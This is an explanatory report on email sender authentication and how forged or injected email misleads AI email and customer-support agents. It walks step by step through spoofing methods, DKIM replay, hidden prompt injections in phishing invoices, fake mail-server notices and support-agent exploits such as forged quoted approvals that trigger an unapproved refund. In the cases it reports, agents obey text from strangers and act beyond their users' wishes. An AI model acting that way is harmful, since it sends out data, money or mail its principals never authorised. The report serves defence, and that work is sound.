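In August 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling* that, despite the repairs, 19 public email services, 1,577 private ones, five open-source mail programs and one gateway were still vulnerable to the original attack or to new variants.

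### When a provider vouches for too many senders

Smuggling affected so many domains because they shared servers. When a million companies list the same internet address in their SPF records, SPF can't show which of them a message came from. SEC Consult could use GMX's servers to send as web.de, a separate email service, because web.de's SPF record also included those servers. The very broad SPF records that Czybik and colleagues counted carry the same risk.

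A shared provider therefore has to stop its customers from writing as one another. Chen and colleagues tested eight providers, and only Outlook.com prevented it. Fastmail accepted any address in the From line. Others checked one address and ignored a second, which the recipient's email program might display. Each provider added its own DKIM signature to these messages, so they passed DMARC. Shen and colleagues found a similar weakness in Zimbra, a mail system that companies run themselves. In its default settings, any user could send as any colleague.

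Dark Reading's *20 Million Trusted Domains Vulnerable to Email Hosting Exploits* reports on later work by PayPal researchers, who thought more than 50 vendors might be affected. They warned that email gateways in their default configuration were still open to smuggling.

Forwarding services can vouch too widely as well. Shen and colleagues had an account at Alibaba Cloud, whose email domain is aliyun.com, and wanted to impersonate that domain's administrator:

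1. From their own server, they sent their Alibaba account a forged email from admin@aliyun.com.
2. They had set the account to forward everything to another mailbox they controlled. Alibaba signed each forwarded message with its DKIM key without checking whether the original was genuine.
3. They now had a forged email with a valid aliyun.com signature, and sent it from their own server to a Gmail account.

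SPF passed for the researchers' domain, and DKIM and DMARC passed for aliyun.com. Gmail delivered the message to the inbox without a warning. Yahoo and Microsoft's Office 365 also signed forwarded mail too freely. Alibaba pointed out that the DKIM standard encourages forwarders to add signatures, but accepted that signing unverified mail was risky and promised to address the risk.

ARC, which records earlier authentication results for forwarded mail, was little help at the time. Only three of the 30 services used it, and two of those made mistakes. Zoho, for example, recorded a DMARC pass for a forged message that had reached it through Gmail.

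In 2025, criminals abused Microsoft 365's Direct Send feature to send emails that did not have to pass the checks. Direct Send lets office devices such as printers and scanners email people in the company without logging in. An attacker needed only the recipient's email address and the address of the company's mail gateway, according to the *Weekly review* (2025) from Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI. Varonis' *Ongoing Campaign Abuses Microsoft 365’s Direct Send to Deliver Phishing Emails* (2025) explains that the gateway address follows a predictable pattern.

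The security company Varonis identified more than 70 targets, mostly in the United States, in a campaign that began that May. In the cases it investigated, employees received emails that seemed to come from their own addresses. The messages looked like voicemail notifications and came with a PDF. A QR code in the PDF led to a fake page that collected Microsoft 365 passwords. Varonis noticed one case because of activity from a Ukrainian internet address, although nobody had logged in from there.

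The headers that Varonis published show that the email failed authentication, with an SPF softfail, no DKIM signature and a DMARC failure. Microsoft's servers delivered it anyway, with a result code that Microsoft uses when it overrides a domain's "reject" policy. Varonis suggests that filters may have treated the messages as internal mail. An AI assistant that checked internal email less strictly would have made the same mistake.

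Microsoft offers a setting that blocks Direct Send, but administrators have to turn it on. Lilley (2025) warns in *Attackers Are Abusing Microsoft 365* that turning it on without preparation can stop printers, scanners and business software from sending mail.

### When the checks are right and the reader is wrong

A forger can do without these technical tricks by registering a domain that looks like Northmill's, such as northmi11.example, with two ones in place of the two l's. As its owner, the forger can publish correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC records. The email then passes every check, and the verdict is accurate, because the owner of northmi11.example did authorise it.

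Some lookalikes are impossible to spot by eye, because domain names can contain characters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin letters. Shen and colleagues sent an email from a domain with a foreign character in place of the first "p" in "paypal", and iCloud displayed the sender as admin@paypal.com. Ten of the 30 services displayed such addresses this way. Web browsers already had defences against the trick, but among the email services only Coremail, a Chinese provider, had fixed it, by putting spaces around the foreign characters. A program that compares the sender's address with Hale's stored address, character by character, would detect the difference.

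Changing the display name is easier still, since none of the three protocols checks it. Email programs can also make forged mail more convincing. When Hu and Wang forged mail from someone the recipient already knew, or from another user of the same service, 25 of the 35 services automatically showed that person's photo, contact card or past emails beside it. In experiments with 913 people, Hu and Wang found that warnings reduced risky behaviour, but less when the phishing email caught people off guard in real life.

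An attacker who takes over a mailbox can send email from its owner's real address. The Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign between April and June 2025 in which Russian state-backed hackers posed as the US State Department and tried to get app passwords from prominent academics and others. An app password is a code that lets an email program into an account without the usual second login step. If someone took over Hale's mailbox this way and sent the accounts assistant a request, Northmill's server would sign and send it just as it does hers.

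### The Google security alert

In April 2025 some Gmail users received an email from one of Google's no-reply addresses. It said that the authorities had served a subpoena for the contents of their accounts, and it linked to what looked like a Google support case. vpnMentor reports that the case of one recipient, Ethereum Name Service engineer Nick Johnson, drew attention to the scam. The email passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Google had sent and signed the original.

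EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* examines the headers of one copy and describes how the company reproduced the attack:

1. The attacker registered a domain whose name resembled that of a Google mail server and opened a mailbox there with Namecheap, a domain registration company.
2. Using the same domain, the attacker started a free trial of Google Workspace, Google's office software, and proved to Google that they owned the domain. Email for the domain still went to the Namecheap mailbox.
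3. The attacker created an app of the kind that asks for access to people's Google accounts. Google let developers type almost anything in the field for the app's name, so the attacker entered the whole phishing message, including its link.
4. The attacker gave the app access to their own account. Google automatically emailed them a security alert that included the app's name, and signed it with DKIM.
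5. The alert arrived in the Namecheap mailbox, where a forwarding rule sent it on to the victims.

In the copy that EasyDMARC traced, the message also went through an Outlook account and a separate relay before it reached Namecheap. Namecheap's forwarding server put its own domain in the envelope, so SPF passed, but for a domain that did not align with the From line. The DKIM signature that the server added did not align either. But Google's signature was still valid because the parts of the message it covered had not changed. That signature's domain matched the From line, which was enough for the message to pass DMARC.

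The link made the email more convincing because it led to a page on sites.google.com that the attacker had built to imitate a Google support page. Anyone with a Google account can build a website there.

Resending a signed message like this is called a DKIM replay. It works because DKIM does not tie a signature to one delivery, so a message that Google signed for one recipient still verifies when someone else sends it to a thousand others. Five years earlier, Chen and colleagues had demonstrated replays that also altered the message. Because American Airlines signed only the From line and the body of its emails, the researchers could resend one with a new subject line and make Gmail show the original text as an attachment. Domain owners can prevent such changes by signing more of the headers and by making the signature fail if anyone adds a second From line. Only Yahoo, among the ten providers,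 did the latter. That protection would not have helped against the Google replay, because the attacker did not need to change anything that Google had signed.

Google has fixed the flaw that let the attacker write the alert. EasyDMARC's staff told readers in July 2025 that Google now limits what developers can use as an app name, and in August that other gaps remained. EasyDMARC also advises domains at high risk to change their DKIM keys at least every 30 days. This limits how long a forger can reuse an old message, but it does not stop a forger who resends the message the same day.

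Other services also send notices that contain text from their users. vpnMentor describes a similar case from March 2025, in which genuine PayPal notices about a "gift address" carried an attacker's message. An agent that reads email under a rule such as "trust security alerts from Google" assumes that Google wrote the alert, but DMARC shows only that Google's domain authorised it.

### What full DMARC enforcement would stop

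If every domain owner published a "reject" policy and every receiving server refused all mail that failed DMARC, ordinary forgeries from rented servers would no longer arrive. The Direct Send emails whose headers Varonis published would also be blocked, since they failed DMARC, as would email from made-up subdomains. In 2020, 13 of the 30 services Shen and colleagues tested were vulnerable to email from non-existent subdomains of well-known companies, even though the parent domain's policy should have covered them. But companies would also lose genuine mail that fails DMARC after passing through a mailing list.

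Enforcing DMARC would do little to stop attacks that exploit differences in how programs interpret the same message. Chen and colleagues assumed that the impersonated company had set up all three protocols correctly and that the receiver rejected every DMARC failure, but all ten providers were still vulnerable. The only real remedy is to fix the software, for example by making it refuse messages with two From lines.

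Enforcement would also not stop SMTP smuggling, because an aligned SPF pass is enough for DMARC. In SEC Consult's test against its own Cisco gateway, a smuggled message from an iCloud address passed DMARC without a DKIM signature. That message would have failed if the engineers who revised DMARC had agreed to remove SPF from the standard, but so would genuine mail from every company that hasn't set up DKIM. Enforcement would not catch Alibaba's mistaken signature either, because it was valid.

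Lookalike domains, hijacked mailboxes and the Google alert all pass DMARC correctly, so a stricter policy would not stop them. DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, could help with replays. Its signatures would cover the envelope addresses, so a victim's server could detect that Google had addressed the alert to someone else, who passed it on. The server still could not detect that the app's name contained text written by a stranger.

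## What an email agent is shown about the sender

The mail server that checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC is a separate program from the language model, so its verdict can help the accounts assistant only if the assistant receives it. Between the two are a mailbox, the interface software uses to fetch mail, and the developer's code that turns each email into text for the model, and any of these can leave out the verdict.

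### From the mail server to the model

The server that receives Hale's request can write its findings into the message, in a header called Authentication-Results. For her genuine request, an invented example might look like this:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.assistant.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=mail.northmill.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=northmill.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=northmill.example
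```

The first line names the server that ran the checks, and the other lines give each result and the domain it applies to. A program that handles the message later can read the results without repeating the checks.

But the header is ordinary text, so a forger can write one. Suppose a forger sends a message from a rented server and includes a copy of the header above. The vendor's server finds that DMARC fails and adds its own header, so the message contains two contradictory verdicts under the same server's name. A program that stops at the first "dmarc=pass" it finds may accept the forgery. The server therefore has to delete any incoming header that uses its name before it adds the real one. The assistant's software also has to ignore verdicts under any other server's name, because a forger can make up a server name.

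Even a genuine header may not get past the developer's code to the model. Cloudflare's *Email agent*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, lists what this code receives when an email arrives: the sender's address, the recipient's address, the headers, the message's size and a way to fetch the whole message. There is no separate field for the authentication verdict, so if the receiving server recorded one in a header, the developer has to find it there and pass it on. The sample support agent in Gauvin and Falcão's *Cloudflare Email Service* saves the sender's address, the subject, the body and the message's ID. A model working only from that record could not tell whether the email had passed DMARC.

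The address field is also ambiguous. Cloudflare's guide describes it only as the sender's email address, which could mean the envelope sender or the header From. If a developer compares Hale's envelope sender with her stored address, the agent will refuse all her genuine requests. Comparing the header From is enough only if the verdict comes with it.

Developers can find out what their agent receives by sending it a harmless forged email and reading the model's complete input. Outsiders can sometimes find out too. Insinuator (2025), a security blog, describes researchers using a mail assistant's chat feature to extract its instructions, the names of its functions and the data supplied to its model. The data included the time, the user's account, stored memories about the user and some information about the open email thread.

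### How a summary loses the address

Suppose the forger doesn't fake Northmill's domain at all, but writes from crook.example under the display name "Ruth Hale". An agent reads the inbox and passes a one-line summary to a second agent, which handles supplier records:

| | Hale's request | The forger's request |
|---|---|---|
| From line | Ruth Hale, ruth.hale@northmill.example | Ruth Hale, office@crook.example |
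| DMARC | pass for northmill.example | pass for crook.example |
| Summary | Ruth Hale wants new bank details for Kestrel Tools | Ruth Hale wants new bank details for Kestrel Tools |

The summaries are identical, so the second agent cannot treat the two requests differently, however good its judgement is. This is the perfect match in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. The first agent produced it by accident while summarising normally, since a summary is supposed to leave out details and an email address looks like one. The developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code copy the full address and the verdict alongside the summary, so that the second agent receives both even if the first leaves them out.

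A forger can also try to influence the summary. In Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, the security company Forcepoint described a laboratory test in which hidden text changed the output of a summariser that had no safeguards. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Gibney's next study used six test emails, with the forged material in plain view, below 30 blank lines or hidden. The attack did not need hidden text, and forged content in an email thread could alter the summary even without wording that resembled a command.

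Similar emails have turned up outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that the security company Barracuda analysed. It looked like internal mail, with the same mailbox in the From and To lines, and its hidden instructions could lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who reads that task in a summary would naturally take it as the assistant's own advice, even though a stranger wrote it.

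### Replies to conversations that never happened

An agent may relax its checks for someone it is already talking to. An email normally carries an identifier, its Message-ID. When someone replies, their mail program copies that identifier into the In-Reply-To header and lists the earlier messages in the References header. Mail programs use these headers to group messages into threads.

The sender's software writes both headers. Cloudflare's toolkit, for example, lets an agent set In-Reply-To when it answers an email hours later, so the reply appears in the right thread. A stranger who has the identifier of one of Hale's messages can do the same, and the stranger's email may appear in her thread. Without the identifier, the stranger can still start the subject with "Re:" and paste an invented conversation below the new text. DMARC does not check whether a conversation took place, so it does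 not detect either trick.

The assistant could search its own sent mail for the identifier. A match would rule out a wholly invented conversation, but it wouldn't establish who sent the reply, because everyone who received the original message has the identifier, and so does anyone who has since gained access to their mailboxes. The assistant would also need to check that the reply came from an address it had written to, with a DMARC pass for that address's domain.

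Forged threads are common in fraud against people. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of over a million emails in which a criminal posed as the chief executive of each targeted company and asked its accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. To make the request more believable, the criminal included a fake invoice and what looked like a forwarded thread between the chief executive and ServiceNow, a software company the criminal was also impersonating. Support systems that accept replies by email face the same problem when a reply quotes a forged approval.

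### Cloudflare's signed replies

Cloudflare offers developers a stronger check on replies. Its agents run as separate instances, each with its own memory, so one instance might hold the accounts assistant's correspondence with Kestrel Tools and another its correspondence with a different supplier. The agent's outgoing mail includes the instance's name and ID in two headers, so that a reply can reach the same instance. If Cloudflare trusted those headers on incoming mail, a stranger could write to any instance by putting its name and ID in them.

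The optional protection uses an HMAC, a short value computed from some text and a secret key. Someone without the key can't produce the right value for a new text, even after seeing many correct examples. In simplified form, the agent computes:

> signature = HMAC(secret key; agent name, agent ID, time)

The exchange then works as follows:

1. The agent sends an email with its name, its ID, the time and the signature in the headers.
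2. The reply brings those headers back.
3. Cloudflare's code computes the signature again with the secret key and compares it with the one in the reply.
4. It also checks the signature's age. The default limit is 30 days, and the developer can shorten it.
5. If both checks pass, the reply goes to the instance named in the headers.

A pass proves that the reply carries a token that the developer's system issued for this instance within the time limit, but not who now holds that token. The signed data, as Cloudflare describes it, does not include the correspondent's address. Suppose the assistant emails Kestrel Tools about an invoice. A clerk at Kestrel could copy the token into a new email and put Hale's name and address in the From line. The signature would pass, and the forged request would arrive in a conversation where messages about Kestrel's payments are normal. The clerk could also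 give the token to someone else, and the described checks would keep accepting it until it expired.

An email that fails the signature check may still reach the agent. In the combined setup that Cloudflare recommends for signed replies, the code first looks for a valid signature and, if it finds none, routes the message by the recipient's address. A public support agent needs this fallback because a new customer's email has no signature. As a result, the agent cannot assume that a message it receives had a valid signature. The developer would have to record which route each message took.

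The secret key does what Gauvin and Falcão say Cloudflare's signature is for, which is to stop forged headers from sending mail to arbitrary instances. A developer who also wants evidence of authorship could sign the correspondent's address along with the other data and require a DMARC pass for that address. The clerk could then no longer reply as Hale, but someone who had taken over the clerk's mailbox could still reply as the clerk.

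### How often attackers claim authority

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest that produced the largest public collection of attacks on an email agent. The 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not asked for. They made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different emails.

The participants supplied a subject and a body, so they had to put any claim about the author into the text. In one successful entry, signed "Nate", the sender reminded the reader about a confirmation he had supposedly asked for earlier, complained that the boss was shouting at him, and promised pizza and beer in return. The assistant's instructions stated that every email came from an outside party and that only the user could ask for a message to be sent, with no exception for friends or colleagues. Nate's email still worked,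 so removing an authorship-based exception from the instructions does not guarantee that the model will ignore claims of authorship.

Abdelnabi and colleagues list "authority spoofing" as one of twelve families of attack, but they did not label the emails by family, so the contest's own data does not show how common it was. The nearest available count comes from a survey of prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), who used a language model to label a random sample of 4,000 attacks from the contest's first phase. One of the researchers also labeled 300 attacks from the wider study without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels closely matched.

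Of the 4,000 attacks, 67% used social engineering, meaning that they gave the model a reason in ordinary prose to comply. Those reasons included urgency, emotional appeals and offers of reward as well as claims of authority, so at most 67% of the attacks claimed authority in prose. Social engineering accounted for 29% of attacks in the standard test sets that Damianakis and Psounis examined, so a developer who tests an agent only on those sets would see it less often than it appeared in the contest.

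Of the emails in the sample, 76% imitated a trusted format, which includes text made to look like the user's turn in the conversation. The two groups overlap because one email can do both. These figures count attempts, successful or not. Only about 2% of the contest's distinct emails achieved their goal.

There is some evidence that claiming authority helps attackers. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that read long documents, includes attacks in which the writer poses as someone with authority, such as an IT administrator in an email thread. These attacks outperformed the existing types of hand-written attack the researchers compared them with.

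### Messages that imitate the mail system

An attacker can also pose as the mail system itself. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, wrote emails containing text that looked like a technical notice from a mail server. The attacker needed only the victim's address and the ability to send an email to it. Each attack had three parts:

1. A false report of a fault, such as a full mailbox.
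2. An invented rule for dealing with that fault.
3. The action that the attacker wanted, presented as the repair.

An agent that would refuse a stranger's request to delete mail might delete it to free up space. Deleting the mail does not seem to conflict with the user's task, because the agent believes it must fix the storage fault before it can continue.

The researchers tested the attack on mailboxes they had set up and filled with invented bills and contacts. They counted an attack as successful only if it had its intended effect, such as a stolen bill arriving in the attacker's inbox. In 480 controlled trials on agents built with four common software frameworks, the attack succeeded 353 times, or 73.5%. Standard prompt injections, which openly told the agent to do something else, succeeded 4.6% to 8.1% of the time. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the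 false author, because the new attack also gave the agent a plausible reason to act.

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 real email applications with different models and mail services, for a total of 870 combinations. They hijacked every application, after fewer than two attempts on average. In 57 of the applications, the agent could act without asking the user to confirm each step. The other six asked before sensitive actions, which limits the damage, but the agent can still give the user a false account of an email.

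The researchers effectively blocked the attack by adding a step that checked the claimed fault against the real state of the mailbox. When the agent receives a notice that the mailbox is full, it can check with the mail server and does not need to know who wrote the notice. The existing applications did not make this check. The researchers informed 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four frameworks. The reports led to 16 CVEs, which are public identifiers for known software flaws. Neither an acknowledgement nor a CVE means that the vendor has fixed the problem.

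The same defence would not settle Hale's request, because the mail server can show how full a mailbox is but has no record of whether the finance director wants to change a supplier's bank details.

### The October 2026 invoice campaign

On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a fraud campaign aimed at both people and agents. It published its account four days later as *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. Trent (2026) describes the details in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

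The emails usually went to financial controllers. The display names and text made them appear to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's own company, and an invented reply chain made the request look like part of an ongoing conversation. The attached invoice, purportedly from a North American cybersecurity company, was for about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

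The attacker had also hidden in each email an instruction for an agent to forward the message, with the invoice unchanged, to what looked like an accounts address at the company's domain. The controller couldn't see the instruction because the attacker had written it in Unicode tag characters, which mail programs do not display but a model may be able to read, and had placed it in a section of the message styled to be invisible.

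Forwarding the email could be dangerous even if the agent didn't pay the invoice, because forwarding would change who appeared to have sent it. The original came from an outsider using an executive's name. An agent acting from the controller's mailbox would forward it from the controller's real address, so the forwarded copy could pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC for the company's domain. An accounts assistant that trusted the controller would then receive the outsider's invoice from a sender it trusted.

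Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent describes no case in which an agent forwarded the invoice or a company paid it, so the campaign is evidence that criminals are trying this method, but not that it has earned them money.

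## Support tickets opened and continued by email

A support desk has to work out which customer sent each email. Most companies leave this to a ticketing system such as Zendesk or Atlassian's Jira Service Management. The system turns each email into a ticket, a record with the customer's name, the conversation so far and the state of the request. An AI agent that works on tickets usually takes the customer's identity from this record, so the ticketing system attributes the email to a customer before the agent reads it.

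### How an email becomes a customer

Suppose Northmill's customers write to support@northmill.example. One of them, Owen Price, asks about a late order from his address, owen@pricejoinery.example. The ticketing system makes three decisions:

1. It looks up the sender's address. If a customer record has that address, Price becomes the ticket's requester, the person whose request it is. Otherwise the system may create a new record.
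2. It looks for a reference to an existing ticket. If it finds one, it adds the email to that ticket as a comment. If not, it opens a new ticket.
3. It may add anyone Price copied in, so that they can follow the conversation.

For the second decision, Zendesk checks an email's In-Reply-To and References headers, its body and the receiving address. The body or address may contain a code for a particular ticket, and Zendesk's documentation notes that anyone can put such a code in an email. According to Atlassian's *Emails create comments instead of work items in Jira Service Management Cloud*, Jira first checks whether the sender may write to the project, then whether the subject contains a ticket's key and the sender is involved in that ticket, and finally whether the headers match an email it has already processed. As in ordinary email threads, these references show which conversation an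 email belongs to, but not who wrote it.

Both systems restrict replies from an address that isn't already on the ticket. A Zendesk employee told a customer that Zendesk turns these replies into internal notes so that the wrong people can't join a conversation unnoticed. Jira opens a new ticket by default. According to Atlassian's *Allow external emails to be added as comments on issues*, an administrator can instead allow them as comments, which Jira labels "NOT A REQUEST PARTICIPANT". Neither safeguard stops a forger who uses Price's address, because both only check the claimed address against the people on the ticket.

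According to one Zendesk help answer, if an email has a Reply-To line, which tells the recipient where to send replies, Zendesk identifies the author from that line instead of the From line. DMARC doesn't check Reply-To, so an email could pass DMARC for the sender's own domain while the ticket shows someone else as the author. If the two addresses differ and the Reply-To address belongs to a member of the support staff, Zendesk suspends that person's ability to change tickets by email until an administrator restores it. If the address belongs to a known customer, Zendesk only flags the comment.

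### What Zendesk and Jira authenticate

Zendesk always applies sender authentication to a company's support staff. For customers' email, Zendesk offers administrators a setting with three levels:

| Level | What Zendesk checks |
|---|---|
| Minimal | All email, but it suspends only blatant forgeries |
| Native traffic | Email sent directly to an address that Zendesk provides |
| Native and forwarded traffic | Also email that the company forwards from its own address |

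A suspended email waits in a separate queue until someone reviews it. If the company leaves the setting off, forged emails can arrive as ordinary tickets, according to another Zendesk help answer.

Zendesk (2025) introduced the three levels in August and recommended starting with native traffic. But many companies forward all email from an address like support@northmill.example to Zendesk, so this first step does not cover the address their customers use. The third level covers that address but may suspend genuine forwarded email, a problem Zendesk now tries to reduce by reading ARC headers.

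Jira is stricter about email sent to addresses that Atlassian provides. Jira Service Management blocks this email if it fails DMARC, even when the sender is on an allowlist, and customers cannot turn this off, according to Atlassian's *Jira and Jira Service Management Cloud DMARC settings*, updated on 31 July 2026. However, Atlassian's *Manage DMARC authentication for incoming emails* still describes a switch for this on paid plans. The built-in check doesn't cover a mailbox that a company connects itself, so the company has to enforce DMARC there. The check also can't catch a forged email from Price if pricejoinery.example has no DMARC record.

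Zendesk lets some doubtful emails through with a warning icon beside the comment. The icon can mean that the message may not have come from the address shown. It appears inside the ticket but not in staff's ticket lists, and it doesn't block work on the ticket.

Zendesk's developer guide, *Ticket comments*, shows that a comment's text and its flags are in separate fields. Flag 14 means "This message might not have been sent by the user", and flag 3 means that the author was not signed in. If the developer passes only the text to the model, the AI agent reads a forged request without any warning. Software connected to Zendesk can also post a comment under another user's name, so the author field may not show who posted it. Zendesk separately records which account made the change.

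### Three abuses of the support desk

People exploited these systems long before AI agents worked on tickets. In 2017 the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used one to pass himself off as an employee of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab let anyone with a gitlab.com email address join its internal workspace on Slack, a chat service. It also gave its users gitlab.com addresses for reporting issues in their projects by email. De Ceukelaire describes what he did in *Ability to abuse GitLab email issue creation for service verification* (2017):

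1. He signed up for GitLab's Slack with the address of his own project.
2. Slack sent a verification link to that address.
3. GitLab turned the email into an issue in his project, where he could read it.
4. He clicked the link and got into the workspace.

He deleted the account without reading the channels. Slack had checked that he could read mail at a gitlab.com address, and GitLab treated this as proof that he worked there.

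De Ceukelaire called the method Ticket Trick and found it worked elsewhere. According to SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws*, many support portals let people register with any email address, without confirming it, and then read every ticket from that address. An attacker could register as support@company.com, sign up for the company's Slack with the same address, and find the verification link among the tickets. Confirming an address before showing its tickets can prevent this. De Ceukelaire also advised GitLab to move its ticket addresses to a subdomain so that they would no longer look like staff addresses.

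In 2024 a 15-year-old researcher, daniel, found another way to read such tickets. An attacker could email a ticket's reply address, forging the requester's address as the sender and copying in their own address. Zendesk then added the attacker to the ticket and showed them its whole history. The reply address contained the ticket number, which was easy to guess because Zendesk numbered tickets consecutively.

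He used this flaw to revive Ticket Trick. He created an Apple account with a company's support address, and Apple emailed a verification code there. The email became a ticket with Apple as its requester. He opened his own ticket to estimate the number of Apple's ticket, then sent emails with Apple's address forged as the sender to all the tickets with nearby numbers. Once he had the code, he could log in to the company's Slack with the Apple account.

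Zendesk's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, rejected daniel's report because the programme excluded email spoofing. He then told affected companies directly and earned more than $50,000 from them. Zendesk confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024. It began applying a second spam filter to emails that join existing tickets, and it suspended Apple's verification emails and some of Google's. These changes closed daniel's route without requiring every sender to pass authentication. Zendesk found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. It refused to pay daniel because he had contacted other companies before it fixed the flaw.

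In a third abuse, in October 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity received thousands of messages within a few hours from companies including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The abuser opened tickets in the site's name at companies whose Zendesk settings accepted anonymous requests with any email address, and did not need to read any tickets. The companies' systems then sent the site automatic confirmations from their own domains, with subject lines the abuser had written. Zendesk recommends that companies let only verified users open tickets, but leaves the choice to each company. It said it was investigating further preventive measures.

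### Attacks on AI support agents

An AI support agent can also act on the customer's account, so a false identity on a ticket can do more harm. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), written for the bug bounty company Intigriti, describes a series of attacks that De Ceukelaire had presented at the DEF CON security conference. The attacks had earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, which suggests that companies took at least some of them seriously. But the article covers only selected successes and doesn't count the systems that resisted, so it shows that the attacks can work but not how often they do. It also leaves most of the targets unnamed and rarely mentions whether a company has fixed the flaw.

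In one case, a chatbot could email customers a transcript of their chat and continue the conversation by email. The software's check on the sender was flawed, so an attacker only had to forge the From line to make a message look like the victim's. The chatbot then followed the attacker's instruction and sent the victim a phishing email from the company's support address. The email really came from the company, so DMARC would not reveal the deception.

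Other chatbots could read billing statements, edit customers' profiles or transfer money. An attacker could forge a customer's address to request their data, but the reply would normally go to the customer. The attacker got around this by adding their own address to the Cc line, so the chatbot replied to both. The component that looked up the account accepted the forged From line as proof of identity. The reply component then sent the data to everyone on the email without checking whether the customer wanted them to have it.

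The attack resembles the one daniel found in Zendesk, where an attacker gained access to an existing conversation by copying in an address. A chatbot with access to accounts can also fetch information that isn't in the conversation.

### Two addresses in the From line

Some companies authenticated incoming email. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire got past one such check with a message that had two From addresses and a Sender line. Three components each used a different address:

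| Component | Address it used | Whose address it was |
|---|---|---|
| Sender check | First From address | Attacker's |
| Account lookup | Last From address | Victim's |
| Reply function | Sender line | Attacker's |

The attacker's email passed the sender check, but the lookup retrieved the victim's data, and the agent sent that data to the attacker. Earlier attacks exploited the same kind of disagreement between mail programs to change the name a reader saw, whereas this one changed which account the agent opened.

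SPF checks the envelope sender and DKIM checks the signing domain. Only DMARC ties either result to the header From. The article instead says that SPF checks the first From address and DKIM checks the envelope sender. It also wrongly treats the envelope sender as one of two From headers.

The attacker's domain must therefore have been in the envelope as well for SPF to pass. Some other code probably compared the envelope domain with the first From address. If the company had required only an SPF pass, the attacker could have put the victim's address alone in the From line.

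DMARC is designed for a From line with one domain, so a message with two may not get a normal result. The fixes proposed for the earlier attacks would also work here. The mail system can reject such messages, or pass the address it verified to the account lookup.

### The out-of-office reply

An attacker can also get the victim's own mail server to send the instruction. The victim only needs to have an out-of-office reply switched on:

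1. The attacker sends the victim an email that appears to come from the company's support address. Its subject line contains an instruction for the AI agent, such as to send the attacker $100.
2. The victim's server automatically replies to the support address and repeats the subject line.
3. The company's mail system checks the reply and correctly finds that it came from the victim's server.
4. The agent reads the subject line as a request from the customer and acts on it.

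The mail system correctly checked the sender's identity, but the agent wrongly treated every word of an email from the victim's account as written by the victim.

The first email is still a forgery, so the victim's server may reject it if the support address's domain has a strict DMARC policy. The company can also filter out automatic replies. Jira does this by looking for markers in the Auto-Submitted header, according to Atlassian's *How does Jira Service Management process email requests?* The attacker can't remove the marker because the victim's server writes it, but some mail software leaves it out. For example, the email program Thunderbird didn't add the marker to its automatic replies until version 45, after dveditz requested it in the bug report *Filters that "Reply with Template" must add an Auto-Submitted header*.

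### A refund that nobody approved

Email programs often mark quoted text with a ">" at the start of each line. Some support consoles, the screens on which staff read tickets, turn those lines into separate messages under the name of the person quoted. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email in which the attacker invented such a quotation:

1. The attacker asked for a refund and included what looked like an earlier reply from the company's support address, approving it.
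2. The console displayed the quotation as an approved message from the company's staff.
3. The agent took this as internal approval and refunded $4,200.

The console attributed the quoted text to someone without checking who wrote it, and the agent acted on that attribution. Having an employee review the refund in the same console might not have helped, because they would have seen the same false approval. DMARC would not have caught the forgery either, since the attacker could have sent the email from their own address.

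The attack resembles one by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who used forged quotations against an email assistant. In that experiment the model misjudged the quotation, whereas here ordinary software had already presented it as a genuine message. The company can fix the software so that it keeps quoted text as part of the email that contains it. The agent should look for the approval in the company's own records, in a field that only logged-in, authorised staff can change.

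### Attacks without a stolen identity

Some of the attacks worked even when the attacker used their own email address. The email standard allows a comment in parentheses inside an address, and mail servers ignore it. One agent's software copied the whole address, including the comment, into a request to the company's customer database. The attacker had written the comment so that the database server would parse it as a second email address, the victim's. The server returned the victim's profile, even though the mail system had verified the attacker's address. Developers can prevent this by encoding the address before inserting it into a request, or by looking up the customer by a stable ID.

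The researchers also used comments in email addresses to get more guesses at a verification code. One agent required a code from the customer's inbox before it would change a phone number, and it limited the number of guesses. When the researchers added a comment to the email address, the software treated it as a new address and allowed three more guesses. This works only if the old code remains valid and the limit isn't tied to the account or code.

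The phone line can be an easier target. Some automated systems trust the caller's number, which a caller can fake. Others ask for the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report taking over one account by trying the possible combinations.

Support inboxes also receive codes for the company's own accounts, as they did in Ticket Trick. To steal one, an attacker first sends the agent an email forged to look like it came from the social network X, with instructions for handling the next message from that sender. The attacker then requests a password reset for the company's X account, and X sends a genuine code. If the agent still has the earlier instructions in memory, it sends the code to the attacker's server. The agent matches the two emails by sender address, but only the second came from X. Companies can avoid the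 problem by having these codes sent to an inbox that the agent can't read.

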